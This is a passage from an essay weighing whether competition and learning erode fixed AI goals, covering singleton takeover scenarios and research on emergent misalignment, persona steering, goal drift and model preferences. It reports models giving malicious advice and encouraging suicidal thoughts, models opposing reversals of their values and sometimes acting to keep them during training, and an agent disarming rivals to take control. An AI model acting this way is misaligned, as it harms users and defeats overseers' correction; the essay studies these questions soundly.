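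It is harder to refuse if everyone else is taking the pill. Suppose the paperclip machine has a 5% chance of keeping its factories if it turns down a risky upgrade that its rivals have accepted. With the upgrade, it has a 50% chance of keeping them, but there is a 60% chance that the upgrade will corrupt its goal. Its chances of still having both its factories and its goal are:

refuse: 0.05

accept: 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2

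The machine should accept the upgrade, even though it will probably stop wanting paperclips. Without rivals, it could have waited for a safer one. Competition can therefore change an individual agent's values, as well as remove agents with the wrong ones.

### The burdens of a thin goal

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, by a writer who uses the name lumpenspace, restates Land's argument more cautiously. It denies that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is likely, not that one is possible, and it grants that a superintelligence might care nothing for people. Goals that lead directly to more intelligence and more options should have a Darwinian advantage over "semantically thin" ones like maximizing paperclips. To keep a thin goal, an agent would have to:

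1. learn enough physics, biology, economics and strategy to beat its rivals;
2. keep the concept of a paperclip coherent through large changes of ontology;
3. go on treating paperclips as its final goal after learning that it acquired this goal by accident;
4. resist changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptive;
5. defend its resources against agents that pursue power and intelligence directly.

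Any winner would have to carry the first burden, whatever it wanted. The third is a burden only for an agent that cares where its goals came from, and the paperclip machine doesn't. The second and fourth require some work, because the machine has to translate its goal into new concepts and check its upgrades. The fifth matters if this work leaves the machine weaker than its rivals.

*Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* argues that an AI that didn't waste resources on making paperclips would get better at existing than AIs that did, and would eventually displace them. The essay compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point. With skill, the pencil may stay up for a long time, but a puff of wind will eventually knock it over, and it won't stand itself up again.

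Lumpenspace also argues from biology that intelligence is useful in every niche, unlike a claw, which is useful in only one. In humans, intelligence seems to have transformed the drives it was meant to serve, so that an urge to explore the next valley has become a desire to map the radiation left over from the Big Bang. Lumpenspace calls this weak evidence. It is also mixed, because people still have a sweet tooth, as lumpenspace admits. Humans also began with many loose drives that could conflict, so we can learn little from their history about an agent with a single explicit goal.

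The essay lists five findings that would count against it:

- Increasingly capable models keep their literal training targets through major changes of ontology.
- Self-modifying systems protect whatever goals they inherit, without drifting towards a general desire for more options.
- Agents that pursue intelligence routinely lose to agents with rigid, narrow goals in complex environments.
- Reflection doesn't tend to unsettle narrow goals in people or AIs.
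- One system wins control and locks in a thin goal before selection can act. (Lumpenspace says this would make the view less comforting, even if it were true in the long run.)

One reader agreed with the essay but had trouble making it concrete enough to bet on. The second finding explains why, since a paperclip maximizer that is still gaining strength will gather options just like an agent that values them for their own sake. An observer could tell the two apart only in a case where their goals conflict, such as a last chance to turn everything into paperclips.

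### How much is 5% worth?

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* doesn't estimate the size of these burdens, which determines how much they matter. In the comments on Arbital's entry, Yudkowsky's standard was 95% efficiency, while Christiano's was efficiency approaching 100%.

The two standards correspond to two ways that keeping a goal could use computing power. It could always take 5 units, perhaps to store a definition of paperclips, or it could always take 5% of the agent's computing power, perhaps because every new part of the agent needs supervision.

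| Agent's computing power | Efficiency if the goal costs 5 units | Efficiency if the goal costs 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 99.95% | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9995% | 95% |

A fixed cost becomes negligible as the agent grows, so it meets Christiano's standard. A proportional cost never does.

Besides his argument about how little of a mind can ignore its goal, Christiano gave two reasons why having a fixed goal might use up a constant fraction of an agent's resources. First, a powerful agent might contain many internal processes, some of which would spread and undermine its goal unless it constantly worked to stop them. An agent that wanted only to expand its influence could perhaps skip that work and let competition change its character. Second, the most useful algorithms might naturally optimize the agent's own sensory signals, so that it would need a constant fraction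 of its resources to redirect those algorithms towards anything outside itself. He thought these problems were much more likely to affect an agent with human values than one that wanted paperclips.

Yudkowsky thought an agent with human values, at 95% cognitive efficiency and with equal technology, would be at no disadvantage in colonizing other galaxies or in a sudden takeover of the world. He thought it wouldn't be far behind even in a slower race. Christiano called a loss of this size "regrettable but certainly not catastrophic" and offered a toy model.

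Two projects compete, and the more productive one takes over the world. Luck affects both. Each project's productivity follows a log-normal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of a factor of two. About two-thirds of the time, then, a project ends up with between half and twice its typical productivity. One project has a 5% handicap. Its chance of coming out ahead is

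Φ(ln 0.95 / (√2 × ln 2)) = Φ(−0.052) ≈ 0.48

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point, and the √2 is there because both projects vary. A 5% handicap has lowered the project's chance of winning from 50% to 48%.

Christiano added that the handicap matters more over time if the luck averages out. Suppose the projects compete over many rounds, with fresh luck in each, and their productivities multiply together. After n rounds, the handicap (measured in logarithms) is n times as large, but the typical difference in luck is only √n times as large. So −0.052 becomes −0.052 × √n:

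| Rounds | Chance that the handicapped project is ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48% |
| 10 | 43% |
| 100 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 5% |

The same luck might persist over time. If one project is ahead because it has a better team, and it keeps that team, the chance stays at 48% no matter how long they compete.

The handicap also matters less when luck plays a larger part. The handicapped project would win a single round about 35% of the time if productivity typically varied by only 10%, and about 49% of the time if it varied by a factor of ten. More competitors make a handicap worse. Among 100 projects, an average one has a 1% chance of being the best, while one with a 5% handicap has about 0.83%. The handicap reduces its chance by a sixth, compared with a twenty-fifth when there were only two projects.

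Combining the model with his other views, Christiano guessed that such an inefficiency might cause a loss of tenths of a percent, and he hoped a little coordination would avoid even that. He was more worried that people would underestimate the handicap. He said it is easy to argue sloppily that an approach is 10% as effective as another when it is really 0.0001% as effective. In his model, a project with 10% of its rival's typical productivity would have about a 1% chance of winning a single round, while one with 0.0001% would have almost no chance. Neither he nor Yudkowsky had measured how efficient an agent with a fixed goal would be, so the model shows the effect of a given handicap but not that one exists.

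### Making the paperclips later

Defenders of orthogonality can reply to Land, as they did to the worry about electromagnetism, that a paperclip maximizer will pursue intelligence as a means to making more paperclips.

This also answers the complaint about useless paperclips. Suppose two machines each start with 1 ton of resources, and whatever they invest doubles each year. The first invests everything. The second is impatient, so it turns a tenth of its resources into paperclips at the start of each year and invests the rest. After 20 years, each machine turns all it has left into paperclips.

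| | Tons after 20 years | Total tons of paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| Patient machine | 2^20 = 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| Impatient machine | 1.8^20 ≈ 127,000 | about 143,000 |

The impatient machine would fall behind a rival that made no paperclips, but it is also bad at making paperclips. The patient machine keeps up with the rival for 20 years and ends up with seven times as many paperclips as the impatient one. During those years, no one could tell from its investments that it wanted paperclips.

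Patience works only for some goals. A machine that wanted as many paperclips as possible by Friday couldn't wait 20 years. Even a patient machine can't safely spend its resources on its goal until the competition ends or eases. If rivals would always overwhelm it as soon as it stopped investing, it could survive indefinitely without ever making a paperclip. It would still be value-locked, but its goal would only motivate it to compete.

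Lumpenspace accepts that a paperclip maximizer could do science and hoard computing power "for now", but argues that competition also tests whether an agent's motives hold up through reflection, changes of ontology and events nobody anticipated. The second, third and fourth burdens therefore apply here too. An agent that valued intelligence for its own sake would also face them. It would have to decide what counted as intelligence after its theory of minds changed, and check that its upgrades made it more intelligent and not just better at passing its own tests.

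An agent that wants intelligence above everything else would also have a temptation that the paperclip machine lacks. If solving the twin primes conjecture would make it more intelligent, while building a fence would protect it from a rival, it might choose the conjecture and lose. Competition favors whatever helps an agent survive and spread. Intelligence often helps, but putting it first may be another handicap.

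### A winner that ends the race

The paperclip maximizer may only need to win once. If it pulled far enough ahead, it could disarm every rival and prevent new ones from arising. Researchers call an agent with this much control a singleton. A singleton could be much less efficient than the agents it kept from arising, because it wouldn't have to compete with them. In Christiano's model, a project with a 5% handicap has a 48% chance of winning if a single round decides everything, because it avoids the disadvantage that would build up over 1,000 rounds.

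Lumpenspace treats this as the crux and gives two answers. The first is that a singleton still needs intelligence, because it has to repair itself, police its descendants, and prepare for threats it can't fully predict. The second is that the story requires an agent reflective enough to conquer the world that still never notices its goal is an accident of its training.

The first answer is right that a singleton has to remain intelligent, but it can do so to protect its paperclips, and it needn't become more intelligent than that requires. The second answer assumes that noticing the accident would weaken the goal, which is the third burden again.

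The hardest part for an agent with fixed goals may be policing its descendants. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* predicts that even an AI that had displaced all the others would eventually fragment into competing AIs. Suppose such an AI, a singleton, runs a million copies of itself, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of developing a faulty goal. A fault will appear about once every thousand years, or about a thousand times in a million years, and the singleton has to catch each one before it spreads. It could have the copies check one another. Selection can start again only if a faulty copy survives long enough to reproduce, so a singleton that checks well can prevent it for a very long time, though perhaps not forever.

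### Ants

Another of lumpenspace's readers doubted that more intelligent agents would win. The reader argued that ants are enormously successful because evolution, though slow, has fitted them closely to their surroundings. Small programs could copy themselves using almost no resources and take useful mechanisms from their competitors far more reliably than DNA allows. Huge numbers of these fast, varied and fairly simple agents might therefore beat a few brilliant ones.

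Lumpenspace replied that ants aren't competing with us to rule the universe, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. That may be true of ants, but people have long tried to eradicate some kinds of insects and bacteria and have often failed, despite being far more intelligent. A program that copied itself in minutes would be even harder to eradicate.

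If simple self-copying agents won, a highly intelligent paperclip maximizer would lose, but so would a highly intelligent agent that valued intelligence for its own sake. Selection would then threaten intelligent agents in general, whether or not their goals were fixed.

### Evolved minds and designed ones

Competition has already produced intelligent minds through evolution, and Heylighen argues that their knowledge and values evolved together because both served survival. Living things constantly have to rebuild themselves, so they need to tell what helps from what harms. They evolved internal stand-ins for natural selection, such as pain, which warns an animal off a dangerous action before the action can kill it. Their knowledge serves the same purpose. Vision, for example, picks out dangers and opportunities and largely ignores the neutral background. This shared origin, along with the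 frame problem, is why Heylighen calls it unrealistic to separate intelligence from values.

Heylighen also thinks an agent obsessed with one goal would do badly outside a small niche. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to consider termites, rust, floods and burrowing rodents, and how its solutions affected one another. Replacing wood with metal would stop the termites but introduce rust, and replacing the metal with concrete would stop the rust, but concrete rots too. An animal avoids this endless list by having many values that keep one another in check. For example, if the crack of a twig frightens it, it stops what it is doing and runs.

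But an agent with one final goal can have many proxies. The paperclip machine could have a learned alarm that interrupts its work when something unexpected happens, and habits for judging which obstacles matter. It would then have much of the animal's flexibility while keeping paperclips as its only final goal, as long as it could keep its proxies from drifting. No one with limited computing power would build a machine that tries to calculate everything from its goal, which is the kind of machine Heylighen's argument applies to.

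The history of evolved minds also doesn't show how an engineer must build one. Natural selection preserved whatever helped organisms survive and reproduce, whether or not it kept values separate from knowledge. An engineer can choose a goal first and then build a machine that learns about the world to achieve it. The machine will still need to judge what is relevant, but it can do so by what helps make paperclips instead of what helps it survive. The engineer can also include a protected store for the goal, even if a machine without one would be slightly more efficient.

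Heylighen himself draws a sharp line between organisms and AI. An AI system doesn't produce or maintain itself, and it hasn't had to compete for food. People select technologies for their usefulness, so he sees no reason to expect an AI to develop a drive to survive or dominate. (He has a separate argument that language models mix knowledge with values, which depends on how they are trained.)

This counts against Land as much as against anyone who generalizes from animals. As long as users decide which systems get copied, a system survives by doing what they want. If they want a program that plans deliveries and never takes up any other project, a fixed goal is an advantage. A program that neglected the deliveries to improve its own mind would lose its users.

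The protection lasts only while people choose which AI systems to run and copy. If AI systems earned their own money, paid for their own computers and made their own copies, the ones best at doing so would become more common, whether or not they were useful to anyone. To make a fixed goal last in those conditions, an engineer would have to limit competition among the systems as well as protect the goal.

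## Do trained AI systems keep values apart from what they learn?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have no protected store for goals like the one an imaginary engineer gave the paperclip machine. A language model is a neural network that predicts text, and its parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers, hold everything it has learned. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge collection of text, and in post-training, it learns to answer as a helpful assistant. Both stages adjust the same parameters, and neither reserves some for knowledge and others for dispositions, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

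Developers usually freeze a model's parameters before releasing it. This preserves the model's dispositions but also stops it from permanently learning anything. If someone froze the paperclip machine on its first day, it would still want paperclips in a thousand years, but it would also still know only as much metallurgy as a hobbyist. So if a frozen chatbot behaves the same way in June and December, that doesn't show that values can survive learning. Researchers can look for better evidence by training a model further and checking what else changes, or by watching a frozen model during a long conversation, when it can still take in new information.

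### A narrow lesson with wide effects

Jan Betley and colleagues took the first approach in 2025. They fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code paired with answers that contained security flaws. Afterwards, the model also gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. They called this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect with bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice in the same subjects didn't have this effect. The researchers also produced the effect in another model, o3-mini, by rewarding it for wrong answers, without showing it any bad answers.

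To find out why, they compared GPT-4o's activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes text, before and after the training. They used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into about 2.1 million features, many of which people can interpret. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

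Wang and colleagues think the model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining. Training on the new data then strengthens a character who gives bad advice, because that character makes the bad answers in the data more likely. The character's other bad habits are strengthened with it. Later work on four other models fits this explanation. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62% by strengthening a single feature. When they searched a million web documents for the likely origins of such features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination.

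A model that predicts novels has to learn how villains talk, and the internal feature that represents this knowledge can also make the model talk like a villain. So part of what the model has learned about people is also a disposition that training can switch on. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) found that this overlap begins early in OLMo-3-7B. After only 0.22% of pretraining, when the model could barely write coherent text, its activations already contained directions that could make it more evil, sycophantic, impolite or humorous. These directions still worked on the finished assistant.

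In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model on risky financial advice without making it misaligned in general, by varying how fast the model learned. None of the learning schedules they tried made a model much less misaligned in general while teaching it the advice equally well. In most of their experiments, the better a model learned its narrow lesson, the worse it behaved elsewhere. They also trained models on people's answers to chemistry questions from a website where readers vote on answers. The least popular answers caused more misalignment than the most popular ones, but even the most popular caused some.

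The chemistry result comes closest to supporting critics of locked values, because the models were learning legitimate material and still behaved worse afterward. But the new training may have overwritten the effects of earlier training, including safety training, without the knowledge itself changing the models' values. The insecure code is even less like evidence about the world, because it taught the model a way of behaving, which the model then generalized.

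These results show that ordinary training doesn't make a model's dispositions impossible to change. But most of the models didn't change very consistently. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers to unrelated prompts 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time. The change is also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the model that had learned insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 short steps, and its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Training it on correct health advice worked almost as well. The insecure code may have suppressed the model's old dispositions without erasing them.

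In all these experiments, people, not the model, chose the training data. An agent that redesigned itself could refuse data that it expected to corrupt its goal, as Gandhi refuses the pill. But it would have to predict which data would do that, and few people would have guessed that training on bad advice about cars could make a model recommend robbing banks. The agent might do better to monitor its own activations. When only 5% of the training answers were bad, the toxic persona feature was already more active, although the model still scored 0% on the researchers' misalignment test.

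### Holding a trait steady

If a trait corresponds to a direction in a model's activations, an engineer might be able to hold the trait steady while the model learns other things. Researchers call such a direction a persona vector. To find the one for flattery, they have the model answer questions as a flatterer and then as someone frank, average the activations in each case, and subtract the frank average from the flattering one. Adding this vector to the model's activations makes the model flatter people more, and subtracting it makes the model flatter them less.

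Preventative steering uses this to limit how much a model learns an unwanted trait. Suppose the engineer has to train a model on useful data that is full of flattery. Normally, training would adjust the parameters to produce flattery. If she adds the flattery vector during training, the model already flatters, so the parameters need to change less. She removes the vector after training. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, applied the method while teaching a model new facts, which is close to what an engineer with a value to protect would want to do.

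In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the method affects anything besides the trait it targets. They fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) or hallucination (making things up). Without steering, this raised the models' scores for the trait from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table shows the results of steering against hallucination at full strength. The last two columns give the share of harmful requests that succeeded in a standard test.

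| Model | Hallucination score with steering | Harmful requests, no steering | Harmful requests, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The steering had a modest effect on hallucination and a very large, unintended effect on refusals. This side effect was welcome, and may partly have undone damage from the hallucination data, which seemed to weaken refusals on its own. Steering against sycophancy limited that trait more effectively, to 27.9% on Llama, but the share of harmful requests that succeeded on that model rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. Tang and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the exact figures may not replicate. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed in any run, so an engineer who relied on that test would have missed the side effects.

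Persona vectors also work better for some tasks and traits than for others. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors and found that many lost much of their effect when the model's task changed to summarizing documents or writing emails. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that some traits are easy to steer and others are hard, and left open whether a map of these traits would stay accurate after fine-tuning.

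An engineer has to apply this kind of lock from outside the model, where it resists changes that training would otherwise make. So far it works only partially, and it disturbs neighboring traits. An agent in charge of its own redesign could leave out the steering or adopt a new architecture in which the old direction no longer corresponded to anything.

### A goal with its own parameters

An engineer could instead choose before training which part of the network will hold a disposition. Normally, every training example can adjust every parameter. In gradient routing (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024), the engineer blocks some of these adjustments so that certain examples can change only the part of the network she has chosen for them.

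Researchers trained a small agent to move around a grid containing two kinds of target, diamonds and ghosts. They routed what it learned about reaching each kind into a separate module. When they removed the ghost module, the agent headed for the diamonds. This worked even when they had labels for only 1% of the training data.

Their experiments with text suggest why so few labels were enough. They trained a language model so that what it learned from the word "California" went to a single position in its activations. Related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" ended up there too, though nobody had routed them. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Absorption would help an engineer who couldn't label every example of the disposition she wanted to confine, but she wouldn't fully control what ended up in the module.

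Neural networks therefore don't have to mix dispositions, and ordinary language models do so at least partly because of how people train them. But the grid agent kept one goal apart from another, which is easier than keeping a goal apart from everything the agent knows. Both modules presumably contained knowledge about how to get around the grid. Later training could also change a module's goal unless the engineer kept blocking the adjustments. A self-modifying agent would have to want to keep blocking them itself.

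### Drifting within a conversation

A frozen model can still change its behavior as a conversation goes on. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each model's instructions gave it a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. It then received emails and news articles that favored a competing goal, such as profit, though none told it to switch.

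The researchers measured drift by comparing each run with one in which the model faced no pressure. A model that put 80% of its budget into low-emission companies without pressure and 60% with it had a drift score of 0.2. Models given plainly worded instructions to minimize emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37, and those instructed to maximize profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Drift was much lower when the instructions added that the goal was the model's "one and only goal."

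In a harder version, the model had to pursue profit for a while as a means to its real goal, and then return to cutting emissions. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the models drifted. GPT-4o mini did badly after 16 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, but it sometimes failed to sell the profitable stocks it already owned.

To test whether the models had simply lost track of instructions given tens of thousands of words earlier, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared. They think the models were copying the pattern of their own earlier behavior, though they call the evidence only suggestive.

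Newer models resist the pressure much better but can still copy another model's bad behavior. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found almost no drift in models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 over 30 rounds of the original test. They then had these models take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had run badly for 30 rounds. Several continued its behavior, and some stated the goal correctly but failed to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the tests. When the researchers reversed the goal in a model's instructions partway through another test, two of the models kept pursuing the old goal, so a record of past behavior can preserve a goal as well as displace it.

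The instructions in these experiments work much like a read-only value, because they stay in the conversation and the model can't edit them. Even so, the model sometimes acts on its past trades, which serve as a proxy for the goal, instead of on the instructions. Learned proxies posed the same danger for the paperclip machine's protected module.

But a goal in a model's instructions isn't its final value. The model presumably pursues the goal because its training made it follow instructions and try to be helpful. Arike and colleagues noticed that the most effective emails appealed to helpfulness, for example by arguing that higher profits would help pension funds. A model that gave in to such an email may have been acting on the same disposition all along. Its parameters were also frozen, so the drift ended with the conversation. An agent that trained itself on its own past behavior could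 make the drift permanent, or it could notice the drift and train it away, and we can't tell from these experiments which it would do.

A model's character can drift as well as its goal. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 roles and found a direction in their activations that measures how close a model is to its usual assistant character. Conversations about coding kept the models near that character, while conversations with emotionally vulnerable users and requests to reflect on their own workings tended to pull them away. In one case, a model talking to a simulated user in distress eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping the activations within their normal range along this direction reduced such behavior without making the models less capable.

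Reflection is one of the triggers, and critics of locked values expect reflection to change an agent's goals. However, the models slid into bizarre or harmful behavior, which is not much like reasoning one's way to better values. The remedy also shows that an engineer can stabilize a frozen model's character while it goes on taking in new information. It does not show whether she could do so for years in a model that was permanently learning.

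### Do larger models have firmer preferences?

An agent might lock its own values because it doesn't want them to change, but it would need preferences definite enough to protect. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have such preferences. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They asked about each pair several times and in both orders, because a model's answers can vary.

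They then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers, and

P(model chooses x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

For example, if two outcomes have average utilities of 2 and 1 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should choose the first about 84% of the time.

A utility function fitted the choices of larger models better. The largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes, whereas choosing at random would give about 25%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models picked the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

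Mazeika and colleagues also described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and asked the model to compare these futures with other outcomes. Larger models were more opposed to reversals of their strong preferences. This is what Omohundro's argument predicts for an agent that judges a change of values by the values it has now. The researchers stress that it doesn't show models actively resisting such changes. (In other experiments, models have sometimes acted to keep their values during training without instructions to do so.)

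Coherent preferences can still change. The study compared different models at one moment each, and didn't follow any of them through further learning. The researchers later retrained a model so that its preferences matched those of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the new preferences carried over to situations outside the training data. The forced choices also may not reveal what a model values. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued lives in some countries more than in others, but the researchers note that it may deny this if asked directly. Both answers come from the same parameters, and it is hard to say which of them a redesigned GPT-4o would try to preserve.

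More capable models had more similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models had learned from much of the same text, but the diagonality thesis might also explain it. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to train equally capable models on very different material.

### Goals that are hard to learn

Jessica Taylor has since offered a simpler argument against orthogonality, about agents that learn to play the video game Minecraft. She says that rewarding an agent only for beating the game fails in practice, and that the designer does better to reward it for exploring and gathering resources, even though the agent then has goals that differ from the designer's.

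For example, suppose winning takes 20 correct choices in a row, with four options each time. An agent that starts by choosing at random will win about once in 4^20 (roughly a trillion) attempts. If it gets a reward only for winning, it has nothing to learn from until it wins. If it gets a small reward for each correct choice, it needs about four tries to find each one, or about 80 in all.

Taylor concludes that reinforcement learning is not an orthogonal architecture, because some reward functions produce much more capable agents than others. She suspects the same is true of almost every architecture, including the human brain. Evolution favored whatever spread our ancestors' genes, but our ancestors evolved a desire for food and company rather than a desire to spread genes, perhaps because the simpler desires were easier to act on.

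The example is about which goals an agent can learn from scratch by a particular method. It doesn't rule out a brilliant Minecraft player that wants only to win, and Taylor accepts that some other architecture might be orthogonal. A player that already understood the game would gather resources because it could see that they lead to winning. But an agent that starts out knowing nothing can't see that connection yet, which makes it hard to reach that level of understanding.

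This gives some support to the selection argument's claim that real training is unlikely to produce arbitrary goals. It doesn't support the claim that such goals would fade once an agent had them, because no agent in the example changes its goal after learning to play. A designer could also train the player with the extra rewards, then withdraw them and reward only winning. The player might keep collecting resources it no longer needed, as Masha still sorts her lunch into meat and dairy. If it could redesign itself, it would have to decide whether that habit was a waste of time or something it wanted.
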